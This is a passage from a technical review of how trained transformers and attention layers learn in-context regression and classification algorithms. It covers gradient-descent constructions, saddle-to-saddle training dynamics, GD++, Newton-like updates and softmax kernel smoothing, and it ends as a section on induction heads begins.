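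Zucchet and colleagues also tested two older and more nonlinear designs, the LSTM and the GRU, on the regression task. With enough parameters, both did better than one gradient step. The GRU did best, although it is the furthest of these architectures from attention and can't reproduce a linear attention layer. They didn't identify the algorithm it had learned. Still, training found a better solution than the gradient step when the network could express one.

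A second experiment suggests that training finds the gradient step because it is close. Zucchet and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to copy the outputs of a fixed linear attention layer. A perfect copy has zero loss in any architecture that can express it, so the best possible result is the same for all of them. Training found the copy in the gated linear network. The researchers could remove 86 of that network's 100 hidden neurons without changing its function, leaving exactly the minimum of 14 that their theory required. A single LSTM layer can also express the copy, but training didn't find it, and the LSTM did about as badly as the GRU.

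Optimality alone can't explain that difference. Zucchet and colleagues note that the LSTM has to be in a very specific configuration to reproduce attention, which fits the idea that distant algorithms are hard to find. However, they didn't measure that distance, and the LSTM's nonlinear operations may make it harder to train on this task for other reasons.

### What would separate the two explanations

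A decisive test needs an architecture that can run both the closer algorithm and a more distant one whose training loss is equal or slightly lower. Researchers would need to start the weights outside the family they expect to find, and train long enough to see whether a better solution replaces an early one. If training reliably settled on the closer algorithm, a lower loss couldn't be the reason.

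Even the single linear attention layer allows a test of this kind if the tasks lose their symmetry. Suppose that every training task uses the same rule w, without noise. One option is a preconditioned gradient step, with U equal to some constant c times w wᵀ (the table of products of w's entries) and p and a at zero. Its prediction is

v × c × (β · w) × (w · x_query)

Another option sets U and p to zero and a to c times w, which gives

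v × c × (average of yᵢ²) × (w · x_query)

Since yᵢ = w · xᵢ in every training task, β · w is the average of yᵢ², so the two predictions are identical. With suitable constants, both reach the lowest loss possible for the layer. If the rule then changes to −w, the gradient step correctly reverses its prediction, but the other layer doesn't.

Whether training should find the gradient step or the second option depends on how we measure closeness. If w has no zero entries, U needs 100 nonzero weights and a needs only ten, so the second option is closer by number of weights. By distance from zero, the gradient step is closer when w is shorter than 1, and the second option when w is longer. The layer also has other optimal settings on this task, and a forecast would have to rank all of them.

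One can also hold the optimum fixed without changing the tasks by parameterizing the same layer differently, for example with K and Q merged into one matrix or kept separate. If both versions can express the same functions, they have the same lowest loss, so optimality can't explain any difference in how they train.

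## Does rewriting the same layer with different weights change what it learns?

Theorists often merge a linear attention layer's key and query matrices into one. This doesn't change what the layer can compute or its lowest possible loss.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, compared the two versions on linear regression, with a new random rule for every sequence and no noise. A layer can have several heads, and its prediction is

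merged: sum over heads of v × βᵀ U x_query

separate: sum over heads of v × (β · k) × (q · x_query)

where β is again the average of yᵢ xᵢ over the context. A merged head has a number v and a full square matrix U. A separate head, in its simplest form, has a number v and two lists, k and q, so it responds to only one direction in β and one direction in the query. Multiplying k and q out gives a matrix of rank one. If each input has D entries, any D-by-D matrix is a sum of D such matrices, so the separate version can compute everything the merged version can as long as it has at least D heads. A merged head can do all of it alone.

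The researchers started both versions from small random weights, but set the same entries to zero as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had. Both versions therefore compute a preconditioned gradient step throughout training, and only the preconditioner can differ.

### One drop or several

A fixed point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, so training that lands exactly on it stops. The merged version has two sets of fixed points, one containing only the setting with all weights at zero and the other containing the settings with the lowest loss. The gradient is zero at the first because every weight is multiplied by another weight that is zero. This point is a saddle, meaning the loss is flat there but falls in some directions. Training starts very close to it, so the loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops once, abruptly, to its lowest value.

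Zhang, Singh and colleagues solve this process exactly for inputs that vary equally in all directions. Throughout training, the merged layer takes a plain gradient step on the examples, and only that step's learning rate changes. The rate rises along an S-shaped curve from almost zero to 1 / (1 + (1 + D)/N), where D is the number of input entries and N is the number of examples. With four input entries and 31 examples, it ends at about 0.86.

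The separate version has many more fixed points, where training can stall. The covariance of the inputs defines D perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. For every subset of these directions, there is a fixed point at which the layer uses only those directions, so the fixed points represent 2ᴰ different functions. When the starting weights are small, training visits only D + 1 of these functions, adding one direction at a time in order of decreasing variance.

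In the main example, D is 4, the context has 31 examples, the layer has four heads, and the variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 16 fixed points, and training passes through five. The loss after m drops is

total variance − Σ λ_d / (1 + (1 + total variance/λ_d)/N), summed over the m largest variances λ_d

The table gives the resulting values. Its last column is for a single task with a very long context. In that task, the rule's coefficients along the four directions are 2, −1, 3 and 1, and the query is 1 along each, so the correct answer is 2 − 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

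| Variances of the directions in use | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with unlimited examples | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 4 |
| All four | 0.14 | 0 | 5 |

The prediction gets worse after the second drop, from 2 to 1, because an extra direction lowers the average loss over all tasks but not necessarily the error on each one. In each of six training runs from different random starts, the loss dropped four times and plateaued at the predicted heights.

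If training stops on one of the middle plateaus, the layer approximately runs principal component regression on its context. This method fits a linear model using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. The layer's version differs slightly from the textbook one because it computes the coefficients from the examples in the context but uses directions stored in its weights, which come from the training data as a whole. If a context's inputs happened to vary mostly along the 0.1 direction, a layer stopped on the second plateau would still use only the 0.4 direction.

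After the last drop, both versions run the same algorithm, a gradient step with the learning rates already known from the optimality theorems. In this example, these rates are about 2.2, 2.9, 4.2 and 7.4. With unlimited examples, the layer would perform least squares regression, the standard way to fit a linear model.

So rewriting the layer changes which algorithms it learns during training, but not the one it ends with. This counts against a strong form of the closeness hypothesis, in which the arrangement of the weights decides the final algorithm. It supports a weaker form, in which the arrangement affects the intermediate algorithms. The difference matters whenever training stops early, because a layer with separate keys and queries could then be running principal component regression with two components, while a merged layer doesn't pause at a corresponding stage.

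The merged layer favors high-variance directions early in training, but it learns all four directions within a single drop in the loss. During its plateau, the matrices U line up with the square of the covariance, which here weights the directions in the ratio 16:9:4:1. As the loss falls, they rotate toward the final solution, which has the opposite order.

### Why separate heads take turns

The output of a separate head contains the product v × k × q, so the gradient for each factor depends on the product of the other two. If all three factors are around 0.01, the product of any two is around 0.0001. The output of a merged head contains only v × U, so the gradient for each factor depends on the other one, which is around 0.01. The weights in separate heads therefore move away from zero very slowly at first and then speed up sharply.

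Within a head, k and q grow fastest along the direction with the highest variance that the layer hasn't yet learned. The time this takes is roughly proportional to

1 / (variance² × the head's size when the plateau begins)

For heads of equal size, the 0.1 direction takes 16 times as long as the 0.4 direction, so later plateaus tend to last longer.

When a head has grown, its v is large, but its only k and q are already used for one direction. Learning the next direction requires another head, whose weights are still close to zero, so the loss stays flat until that head has grown too. In the merged version, v multiplies the whole of U, so once v grows, it speeds up learning in every direction.

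Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each head several pairs of k and q that share one v. The number of pairs is the head's rank. They used nine heads and inputs with eight entries. Heads of rank 1 produced eight plateaus. With rank 2, the conspicuous plateaus occurred when 0, 2, 4 and 6 directions had been learned, and with rank 4, only at 0 and 4. The plateaus in between became brief or disappeared. By the same rule, heads of rank 8 should produce a conspicuous plateau only at the start, much like merged heads, even though their keys and queries are still separate.

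The intermediate algorithms in the original comparison therefore appear when one head can't carry out the whole algorithm, and their number depends on how many heads it takes. Keeping keys and queries separate isn't enough to produce them. Heads in practical transformers usually have rank D divided by the number of heads, so these models fall between the two extremes.

In this example, an algorithm's closeness to the zero setting can be measured by the distance of its weights from zero or by the number of heads it needs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove that the weights they use to describe each plateau have the smallest total squared weight of any that compute the same function. For the four stages after zero, the distances from the zero setting are about 2.3, 3.4, 4.4 and 5.5, so training reaches the nearest algorithm first. Distance also gives the right order among algorithms that use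 a single direction. Using only the 0.4 direction takes weights of total length 2.3, while using only the 0.1 direction takes 3.4. Counting heads can't separate these two, because each needs one head.

But distance from zero gives the wrong forecast for the merged layer. In that layer, the algorithm that uses only the 0.4 direction is about 2.1 from zero and the full algorithm is about 4.3, yet training doesn't pause at the nearer one. The nearer algorithm isn't a fixed point of the merged layer, because the v used for the first direction also drives learning in the others. Counting heads gives the right forecast here, since the full algorithm needs only one merged head. A good forecast for both versions would use the number of heads to predict where training pauses and the variances to predict which directions are learned first.

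The difference remained when Zhang, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with softmax attention. The merged version again had one abrupt drop, and the separate rank-one version had several, with slow phases in between. This is a reason for caution about theoretical work that merges the two matrices for convenience, including most of the results on the optimal gradient step. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), which studies stage-by-stage learning in multi-head softmax attention, warns that simplified parameterizations, or training one block of weights at a time, can hide the signs of such learning.

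A result about the end of training can survive the simplification, as it does here. A result about the order of learning may not.

### Small networks inside large ones

In one experiment, with variances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the layer with rank-one heads could learn directions of equal variance one at a time. This doesn't fit the explanation that differences in variance separate the drops, because directions with equal variance should then be learned together. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers an explanation as part of a theory that covers much more than attention.

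The theory treats a layer as a sum over interchangeable units. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter slid across the input) or an attention head. Each unit has incoming weights (the keys and queries, for a head) and outgoing weights, which multiply its result.

Suppose a network with one neuron has trained to a fixed point, where its gradient is zero, and the neuron's outgoing weight is 3. A two-neuron network produces the same output if both neurons have the original incoming weights and their outgoing weights are 1 and 2. Each neuron's gradient is equal or proportional to the original gradient, so it is zero too. Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero also gives a fixed point with the same output, if such a neuron outputs zero. Fukumizu and Amari discovered fixed points of this type for ordinary neurons in 2000, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham extend them to convolutional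 kernels and attention heads and add other constructions.

Every fixed point of a narrow network therefore reappears in every wider network of the same design. The best solution with one neuron is usually a saddle in the wider network, because a second neuron could lower the loss further. The plateaus of the attention layer are an example. When a four-head layer is on the plateau where it has learned two directions, it computes something a two-head layer could also compute.

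These saddles can affect learning because training can follow routes from one to another. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A head with all its weights at zero stays at zero. The set of all weight settings with such a property is an invariant manifold, which means training never leaves the set if it starts there. A network of fifty neurons on one of these manifolds may be able to compute only what a single neuron could, and training will then take it to a one-neuron solution.

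Random starting weights are never exactly on such a manifold, so some mechanism must bring them close to one during training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two such mechanisms. Which one operates depends on the relationship between a unit's output and its incoming weights.

In a linear network, which has no nonlinear operations between its layers, a unit's output is proportional to its incoming weights. Small weights then grow exponentially, at a different rate in each direction. The rates are the singular values of the correlation between inputs and answers, which measure how strongly each direction predicts the answer. Suppose two rates are 4 and 1, and the weights start at 0.001 in both directions. When the faster direction reaches 1, the slower one is only at about 0.006. All the neurons end up pointing the same way, and the network acts as if it had a single neuron. If the rates were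 1 and 0.9, the slower direction would already be at 0.5, and the two would reach 1 at almost the same time.

In linear attention, a unit's output depends on the product of its key and query weights, so doubling both multiplies it by four. Growth then depends heavily on a head's starting size. The simplest equation of this kind is

growth rate of v = v²

Two heads that start at 0.010 and 0.005 diverge very quickly under this equation. By the time the larger reaches 1, the smaller has only doubled, to about 0.0099. One head therefore becomes large while the rest stay close to zero, even if the data favors no direction, which explains the equal-variance result. Chance differences in the starting values determine which head grows first, but the direction it learns depends on the data.

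Differences between directions produce low-rank weights, with the learned direction spread over all the neurons, while differences between units produce sparse weights, with one active head for each stage. According to the appendices of the paper's 2025 preprint, networks with sparse weights are also easier to prune because their features are localized in particular units. A researcher looking for a mechanism would therefore examine a few heads in linear attention, but a pattern across the whole layer in a linear network.

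### Number of units as a measure of closeness

In this theory, a function is simple for an architecture if a few of the architecture's units can express it. Training from small weights finds functions that need one unit, then those that need two, and so on. What that means in practice depends on the design:

- For linear networks, it is the rank of the linear map.
- For networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, it is the number of kinks in the function.
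- For convolutional networks it is the number of kernels, and for attention it is the number of heads.

A researcher can often work out the number of units from the architecture and the task before training, which is an advantage over many other measures of closeness. But this number is less specific than a forecast of the mechanism. A linear network that has to learn D directions has as many solutions of rank r as there are ways to choose r directions from D. With ten directions, there are 45 solutions of rank two. Zhang, Saxe and Latham describe predicting which solution training will approach as a nontrivial open problem. For linear attention on regression tasks, the earlier paper could predict this only because the variances ordered the directions.

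The theory makes predictions that don't follow from the general claim that networks learn simple things first. Zhang, Saxe and Latham checked several of them in simulations.

**Width.** Adding neurons to a linear network made little difference, as expected, since the separation is between directions that all the neurons share. Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus, also as expected, since more random starting values have smaller gaps between them.

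The researchers varied the data by making the three relevant singular values follow a power law, then flattening it until the values were equal. In the linear network, every plateau except the initial one disappeared, and the network jumped from using no directions to using all of them. In linear attention, the plateaus became shorter but remained.

**Starting weights.** Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. But plateaus can occur without small starting weights. When a linear network started with large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance, it was far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell immediately, then went through plateaus and further drops, as the theory had predicted. Zhang, Saxe and Latham say that, to their knowledge, nobody had observed this pattern before.

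The last result counts against the idea that distance from zero explains the order of learning, because these networks didn't start near zero. They started close to a set of weight settings that need few units, and that was enough to produce the order.

These predictions are mostly about the timing and number of plateaus, which is weaker evidence about mechanisms than the weights themselves. The researchers also examined the weights in small networks whose target needed two units. They found one effective unit during the middle plateau and two at the end in the linear, ReLU, convolutional, quadratic and attention models.

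The preprint also includes a test on real data, in which networks of 1,000 neurons learned to tell apart two handwritten digits. The singular value that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. As expected, the plateau was longer for 3 and 5. The weights gained one direction at each drop, and a third direction never grew appreciably.

Another experiment in the preprint compares a four-layer linear network with two versions in which a skip connection carries signals past one or two of the middle layers. All three can express the same linear maps. The weights in the bypassed layers could stay near zero, so the version that skipped one layer trained like a three-layer network and the version that skipped two trained like a two-layer network. The more layers a network skipped, the faster it learned. As with keys and queries, the course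 of learning depended on how the weights were arranged.

### Where the theory stops

The fixed points and invariant manifolds also exist in deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The gradient flow assumption may not be very restrictive, since the digit experiment used ordinary steps on random batches of 64 images and still produced plateaus. The choice of optimizer is more of a concern, because a recent optimizer called Muon removes one-by-one learning.

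Much of the argument is heuristic, even for two-layer networks. According to the preprint, a proof for the whole sequence of saddles, starting from generic small weights, existed only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) has since added a theorem for two-layer linear networks, in which each component with singular value σ switches on after a time of about log(1/ρ) / (2σ), where ρ is the small size from which it grows. Between these switch-on times, the prediction contains only the components that have already switched on.

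Some common networks don't meet the theory's conditions. The tanh function, which squashes a neuron's input to between −1 and 1, is nearly linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights begins like a linear one and its neurons line up in one direction. But tanh neurons that point the same way with different strengths aren't equivalent to a single tanh neuron, so this arrangement isn't an invariant manifold. Nothing keeps the network near the one-neuron solution, and the theory can't predict what happens after the first drop. Softmax attention is also outside the two analyzed cases, because a head with zero keys and queries still averages over the sequence. It did learn in stages in the simulations, however.

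Weights that start large and random in every direction are almost certainly far from all the relevant manifolds. Networks that start this way generally don't learn in stages, and their loss declines smoothly. Practical starting weights often fall between the two extremes. At intermediate scales, Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but with less pronounced plateaus.

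Larger networks may differ in other ways. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that the saddle-to-saddle account applies best to early learning and simple settings, and that in more complex settings it becomes mixed with noisy effects involving many dimensions. In transformers, different groups of weights may also change at different stages. In the attention model that *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes, the key and query weights stay close to zero throughout the first stage, while other weights line up in a single direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have not fully established whether this type of training explains how attention heads specialize in realistic transformers.

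It is also unknown whether the fixed points that Zhang, Saxe and Latham describe are the only ones. If they were, then at every plateau in a training curve the network would be running an algorithm that a narrower network could run. But particular datasets might create other fixed points, and a network at one of those plateaus could be running an algorithm that needs all of its units.

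## What do deeper attention networks and softmax attention learn instead?

The construction for one linear attention layer extends to several, since each layer can take a gradient step on the error left by the previous one. If training finds the algorithm closest to the architecture, a stack of K linear attention layers should run K steps of plain gradient descent. This prediction could fail because a stack, unlike a single layer, can run other useful algorithms.

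### Gradient descent that also changes the inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a looped network, which applies the same linear attention layer twice. It beat two steps of gradient descent, even with the best learning rate. Early in training its predictions resembled those of plain gradient descent, but they later moved away and matched a variant that the researchers call GD++. This variant updates both parts of every token, including the query:

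new xⱼ = xⱼ − γ × Σᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ) xᵢ

new yⱼ = yⱼ − (η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ)

The second line is the ordinary gradient step. The first line multiplies every input by the matrix I − γS, where I is the identity and S is the sum of the outer products xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ. If the inputs average zero, S is N times their covariance matrix.

This transformation shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because the directions with the most variation limit the step size and those with the least then need many steps. The usual measure of this problem is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the smallest. GD++ turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so the condition number falls from 5 to about 1.5. Trained networks used a γ of 0.099 for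 contexts of 25 examples. The context and the query go through the same transformation, so a linear rule still connects inputs to answers.

GD++ changes the weights for plain gradient descent only slightly. The x-to-x block of V becomes the identity instead of zero, and the x-to-x block of P becomes −γ times the identity. A single layer gains nothing from transforming the inputs this way, because it computes its prediction from the old ones. The transformation helps only when another layer follows, which explains why the forecast could succeed for one layer and fail for two.

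Networks with five separate layers also beat plain gradient descent, but they matched GD++ only after the researchers tuned a separate η and γ for each layer. The evidence from the weights is weaker here, because averaging the trained and constructed weights usually raised the loss. The match also worsened far outside the training range.

More layers don't always mean more gradient steps. When inputs and answers were given as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer joined each input to its answer.

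### Theorems about several layers

Ahn and colleagues showed that the algorithm depends on which weights the network may use. If the weights can't change the x part of a token, a network with L layers performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They proved that some weight settings then bring the gradient of the loss arbitrarily close to zero while making every preconditioner a multiple of the inverse of the inputs' covariance. When they also let each layer transform the inputs, they found similar settings in which that transformation is a multiple of the identity. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the resulting algorithm is GD++.

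Ahn and colleagues proved that the loss can have several points where the gradient is zero, and such a point doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss. To see where training ends up, they trained three-layer networks on inputs with five entries. The loss fell almost to zero and the weights approached the predicted pattern. The step size grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because later layers receive better-conditioned inputs.

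However, they trained only the blocks of weights that set the preconditioners and input transformations, so the type of algorithm was fixed before training began, as in the single-layer convergence theorem.

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves a stronger theorem for looped networks. The lowest-loss solution runs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and training reaches it. But the guarantee on that solution's error is no better than the one for a single step. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) improves the analysis and shows that two or more loops beat a single layer.

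### Closer to Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a more realistic network, a 12-layer transformer with softmax and eight heads per layer. It learned noiseless regression tasks with 20 input entries and up to 40 examples. They argue that it learned something much closer to Iterative Newton, a method that computes the inverse of S without dividing. Starting from a small multiple of S, the method repeats

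new M = 2M − M S M

and then multiplies the result by Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ to get the weights of the linear model.

Suppose S is the number 4, whose inverse is 0.25, and M starts at 0.1. The updates give 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative error falls from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%, because each round squares it. By contrast, gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant factor, so with a factor of 0.6 the error would still be about 8% after four rounds.

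To compare the transformer with these methods, Fu and colleagues trained a new read-out for each layer, which gave a prediction at every depth. They then listed the errors that the transformer and a candidate algorithm made as examples accumulated, and computed

similarity of errors = (errors of A · errors of B) / (length of A's list × length of B's list)

averaged over many sequences. A value of 1 means that the two lists are proportional. For each layer, they chose the number of steps at which the candidate algorithm matched best.

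The similarity was 0.991 for Iterative Newton and 0.957 for gradient descent, but the number of steps needed for the match differed much more. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations to the match, while the matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and a single layer could add hundreds.

This fits the known convergence rates. To reach an error ε with condition number κ, the number of steps grows as

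gradient descent: κ × log(1/ε)

Iterative Newton: log κ + log log(1/ε)

For κ = 100 and an error of one millionth, these expressions come to about 1,400 and 7, leaving out constant factors.

Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on badly conditioned data. Half of the directions had variance 100 and half had variance 1, with a new random orientation for every sequence. The network performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. Because the orientation kept changing, no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could have solved the problem, so the network had to correct for the inputs in each context.

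By contrast, an LSTM trained in the same way made errors that most resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time. Its predictions also didn't improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues suggest that its limited memory forces it to learn in this way, whereas attention can return to any earlier example.

### How many powers of S each method reaches

All these methods multiply Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ by a polynomial in S. The exact solution multiplies it by the inverse of S, and a polynomial can approximate an inverse over a wide range of eigenvalues only if it contains high powers. The table gives the highest power of S each method can reach, which follows from its update rule.

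| Steps or layers | Gradient descent | GD++ | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 39 | 31 |
| 5 | 4 | 120 | 63 |

Each gradient step raises the highest power of S by one. A Newton iteration roughly doubles it because M appears twice in the product M S M. GD++ roughly triples it after the first few layers because it changes the inputs from which the next layer computes S.

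A linear attention layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, so if its input tokens are polynomials in the original numbers, its output has at most three times their degree. After five layers the limit is 3⁵ = 243. GD++ reaches this limit, whereas five steps of plain gradient descent produce a polynomial of degree 11. Plain gradient descent is the natural extension of the single-layer construction, but it leaves most of a deep stack's capacity unused.

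### Do similar errors mean the same algorithm?

The two groups studied different networks, so both could be right. But the similarity score alone is weak evidence of a mechanism. With 20 unknowns and no noise, most of the error comes from predictions made after fewer than 20 examples. With that few examples, gradient descent and Iterative Newton converge to the same solution and so make the same mistakes, which helps explain why gradient descent also scored 0.957.

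The rate at which the layers improve is better evidence. It counts against plain gradient descent, but it can't identify Newton's method, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also advanced in step with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. By that construction, a 12-layer network can run only four iterations, but the trained network did about as well as 21 iterations, so it must have been using a different procedure.

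The convergence rate doesn't rule out GD++ either. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges about as fast as Newton's method. So the argument over whether transformers run gradient descent or Newton's method is partly about what to call an algorithm that takes gradient steps on inputs it keeps transforming.

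Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, connected the two accounts by reading the algorithm from the weights. They trained linear attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix:

known blocks A and C in the top row, B and the missing D in the bottom row

Linear regression is the case where D is a single number. One version was trained without restrictions, one with very small key and query matrices, and one in which each head saw only part of the data, as if it ran on a separate machine.

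After training, they rounded similar weights to common values and removed small ones, checking that performance didn't suffer. In the unrestricted version, one head per layer was enough, and only three numbers varied between layers. All three versions simplified to the same basic update, which the researchers call EAGLE. For the unrestricted version it is

new A = A − a × A Aᵀ A

new B = B − a × B Aᵀ A

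new C = C − c × A Aᵀ C

new D = D − c × B Aᵀ C

where a and c are step sizes scaled to the largest singular value of A. The extracted rule reproduced the activations of each layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006, which is much more direct evidence than similar final errors.

Lutz and colleagues identify this update as GD++ when a single number is missing. They also relate it closely to Iterative Newton and prove that it converges at a comparable rate, in a number of steps that depends on the logarithm of the condition number. For deep linear attention, at least, "gradient descent" and "Newton's method" each partly describe the same learned update. It is unknown whether Fu and colleagues' softmax network also runs this update, because they didn't extract one from the weights.

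Other evidence suggests that large transformers with similar accuracy may not share an algorithm. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes attacks that alter the context to force a wrong prediction. Attacks designed for one small transformer usually worked on another with the same architecture but a different random start. The larger the networks were, the less well the attacks transferred. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that attacks also transfer poorly between transformers and classical learning algorithms. Poor transfer shows that models that agree closely on ordinary tasks can still differ greatly on other inputs. It doesn't prove that they use different algorithms, because an attack might exploit small flaws in how a network carries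 out a shared one.

The operations available to a network also matter. Linear attention can't divide, but layer normalization, a standard component, divides each token's numbers by their spread. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses this to construct a transformer that approximately computes the exact least squares answer for one input variable, with no gradient steps. The trained networks didn't fully match the construction, and one of them may not have used layer normalization to divide.

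### A softmax head averages labels

With softmax, a single head has a different natural algorithm. If its keys and queries copy the inputs and its values copy the answers, its output is

Σᵢ yᵢ × exp(ω xᵢ · x_query) / Σᵢ exp(ω xᵢ · x_query)

This is an average of the labels that gives more weight to examples similar to the query. Statisticians call it a kernel smoother, or a Nadaraya-Watson estimator after the two people who proposed it in 1964. The kernel is the function that measures similarity, and ω controls how quickly an example's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the query. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) states the identity for arbitrary projection matrices, so it holds both before and after training.

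An average of earlier outputs is badly suited to linear regression. If the earlier examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the average stays between 2 and 4, but the correct output for the query 3 is 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head couldn't match a gradient step, and that adding a second head removed most of the difference.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, worked out what the extra head does. They trained one-layer softmax networks from ordinary random weights on tasks with five input entries, 40 examples and some noise. Networks with at least two heads developed positive heads, which favour examples similar to the query, and negative heads, which favour dissimilar ones and subtract their average. Some networks also had dummy heads with weights near zero. The combined prediction is

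μ × (average with ω = γ, minus average with ω = −γ)

When γ is small, both averages are close to the plain mean of the labels, which cancels. The difference is approximately

(2μγ/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) · x_query

where x̄ is the mean input. This is a gradient step on centred inputs. In the example above with γ = 0.01, the two heads give 3.015 and 2.985 for the query 3, a difference of 0.03. For the query 6 the difference is 0.06. With μ = 200, the predictions are about 6 and 12, both correct. Subtracting one average from another has produced a function that can extrapolate.

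The learned weights support this interpretation. In the two-head network, γ was about 0.13 and μ about 3.5, so the effective learning rate 2μγ was about 0.91, compared with the theory's prediction of 0.88. The single-head network used a much larger ω of 0.52 and remained an ordinary kernel smoother with a higher error. A four-head network had one positive head, two negative heads and one dummy head, but together they made nearly the same predictions as the two-head network.

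He and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at early training. When the weights are small, the gradient pushes each head's ω in the direction of its μ, and its μ in the direction of its ω, so the two end up with the same sign. Another part of the gradient pushes the sum of all the μ values towards zero, which removes the unhelpful mean of the labels. Their analysis assumes the weights already have the simple form seen in the experiments, so it doesn't explain how the full matrices acquire that form.

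Unlike linear attention, softmax attention automatically divides by the total similarity, so a network trained on contexts of 40 examples keeps working on longer ones.

Even the difference between one softmax head and a linear head depends on the data. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that for infinitely long contexts of Gaussian inputs, a softmax head without value biases makes the same predictions as a suitably normalized linear head. Softmax weights the inputs by an exponential, which shifts a Gaussian's mean by an amount linear in the query, so the head's weighted average is also linear in the query.

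### Classification by kernel gradient descent

For classification, *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) describes the softmax head's computation as a different kind of gradient descent. In the paper's tasks, each input is a point on a sphere and belongs to the class of the nearest hidden prototype. The prototypes change with each context, so the network has to infer the classes from labelled examples.

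One gradient step from zero gives each class a score equal to the sum of xᵢ · x_query over the examples of that class, multiplied by a constant. Kernel gradient descent replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, which amounts to taking the step after a nonlinear transformation of the inputs. If that measure is

exp(−|xᵢ − x_query|² / 2σ²)

then for inputs of length one it is proportional to exp(xᵢ · x_query / σ²), the quantity that softmax computes. The softmax denominator acts as a learning rate that shrinks when many examples lie near the query.

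Trained linear attention closely matched an ordinary gradient step, and trained softmax attention usually matched the kernel version of that step. Softmax performed better, mainly because it could learn a suitable kernel width σ. With σ² fixed at 1, adapting the learning rate helped little. A kernel step with the best width but a fixed learning rate reached almost the same accuracy as softmax attention, though its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident.

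Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent from zero is the same computation as kernel smoothing. The two differ only over several layers, where later steps correct the errors left by earlier ones.

Some of the softmax networks learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels, rather than select the labels of similar examples. Dragutinović and colleagues call these strategies elimination and selection. Both appeared with the same architecture and type of task, so an explanation based on closeness would have to account for both.

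### One algorithm or a family

In these experiments, closeness identifies at most a family of algorithms. Gradient descent, GD++, Iterative Newton and kernel smoothing all predict with a weighted sum of the labels, where the weights depend on the inputs, and attention makes such sums easy to compute. But exact least squares and ridge regression also belong to this family, so predicting the family leaves most of the mechanism undetermined.

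Within the family, training usually produced the algorithm with the lower loss. It produced GD++ instead of plain gradient descent when a second layer made GD++ useful, and a gradient step instead of a kernel smoother when a second softmax head made that step possible. A researcher could have predicted both changes by asking which algorithm the available layers and heads can express that performs best on the task, with little reference to distance.

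## Do induction heads form where the architecture makes them cheap?

An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the input. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. A standard transformer does this in two steps, which require two attention layers, but a small change to the architecture can build in one of the steps. Researchers can therefore test whether induction heads form sooner in training when the architecture makes them easier to implement.

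### Two heads and a short sequence

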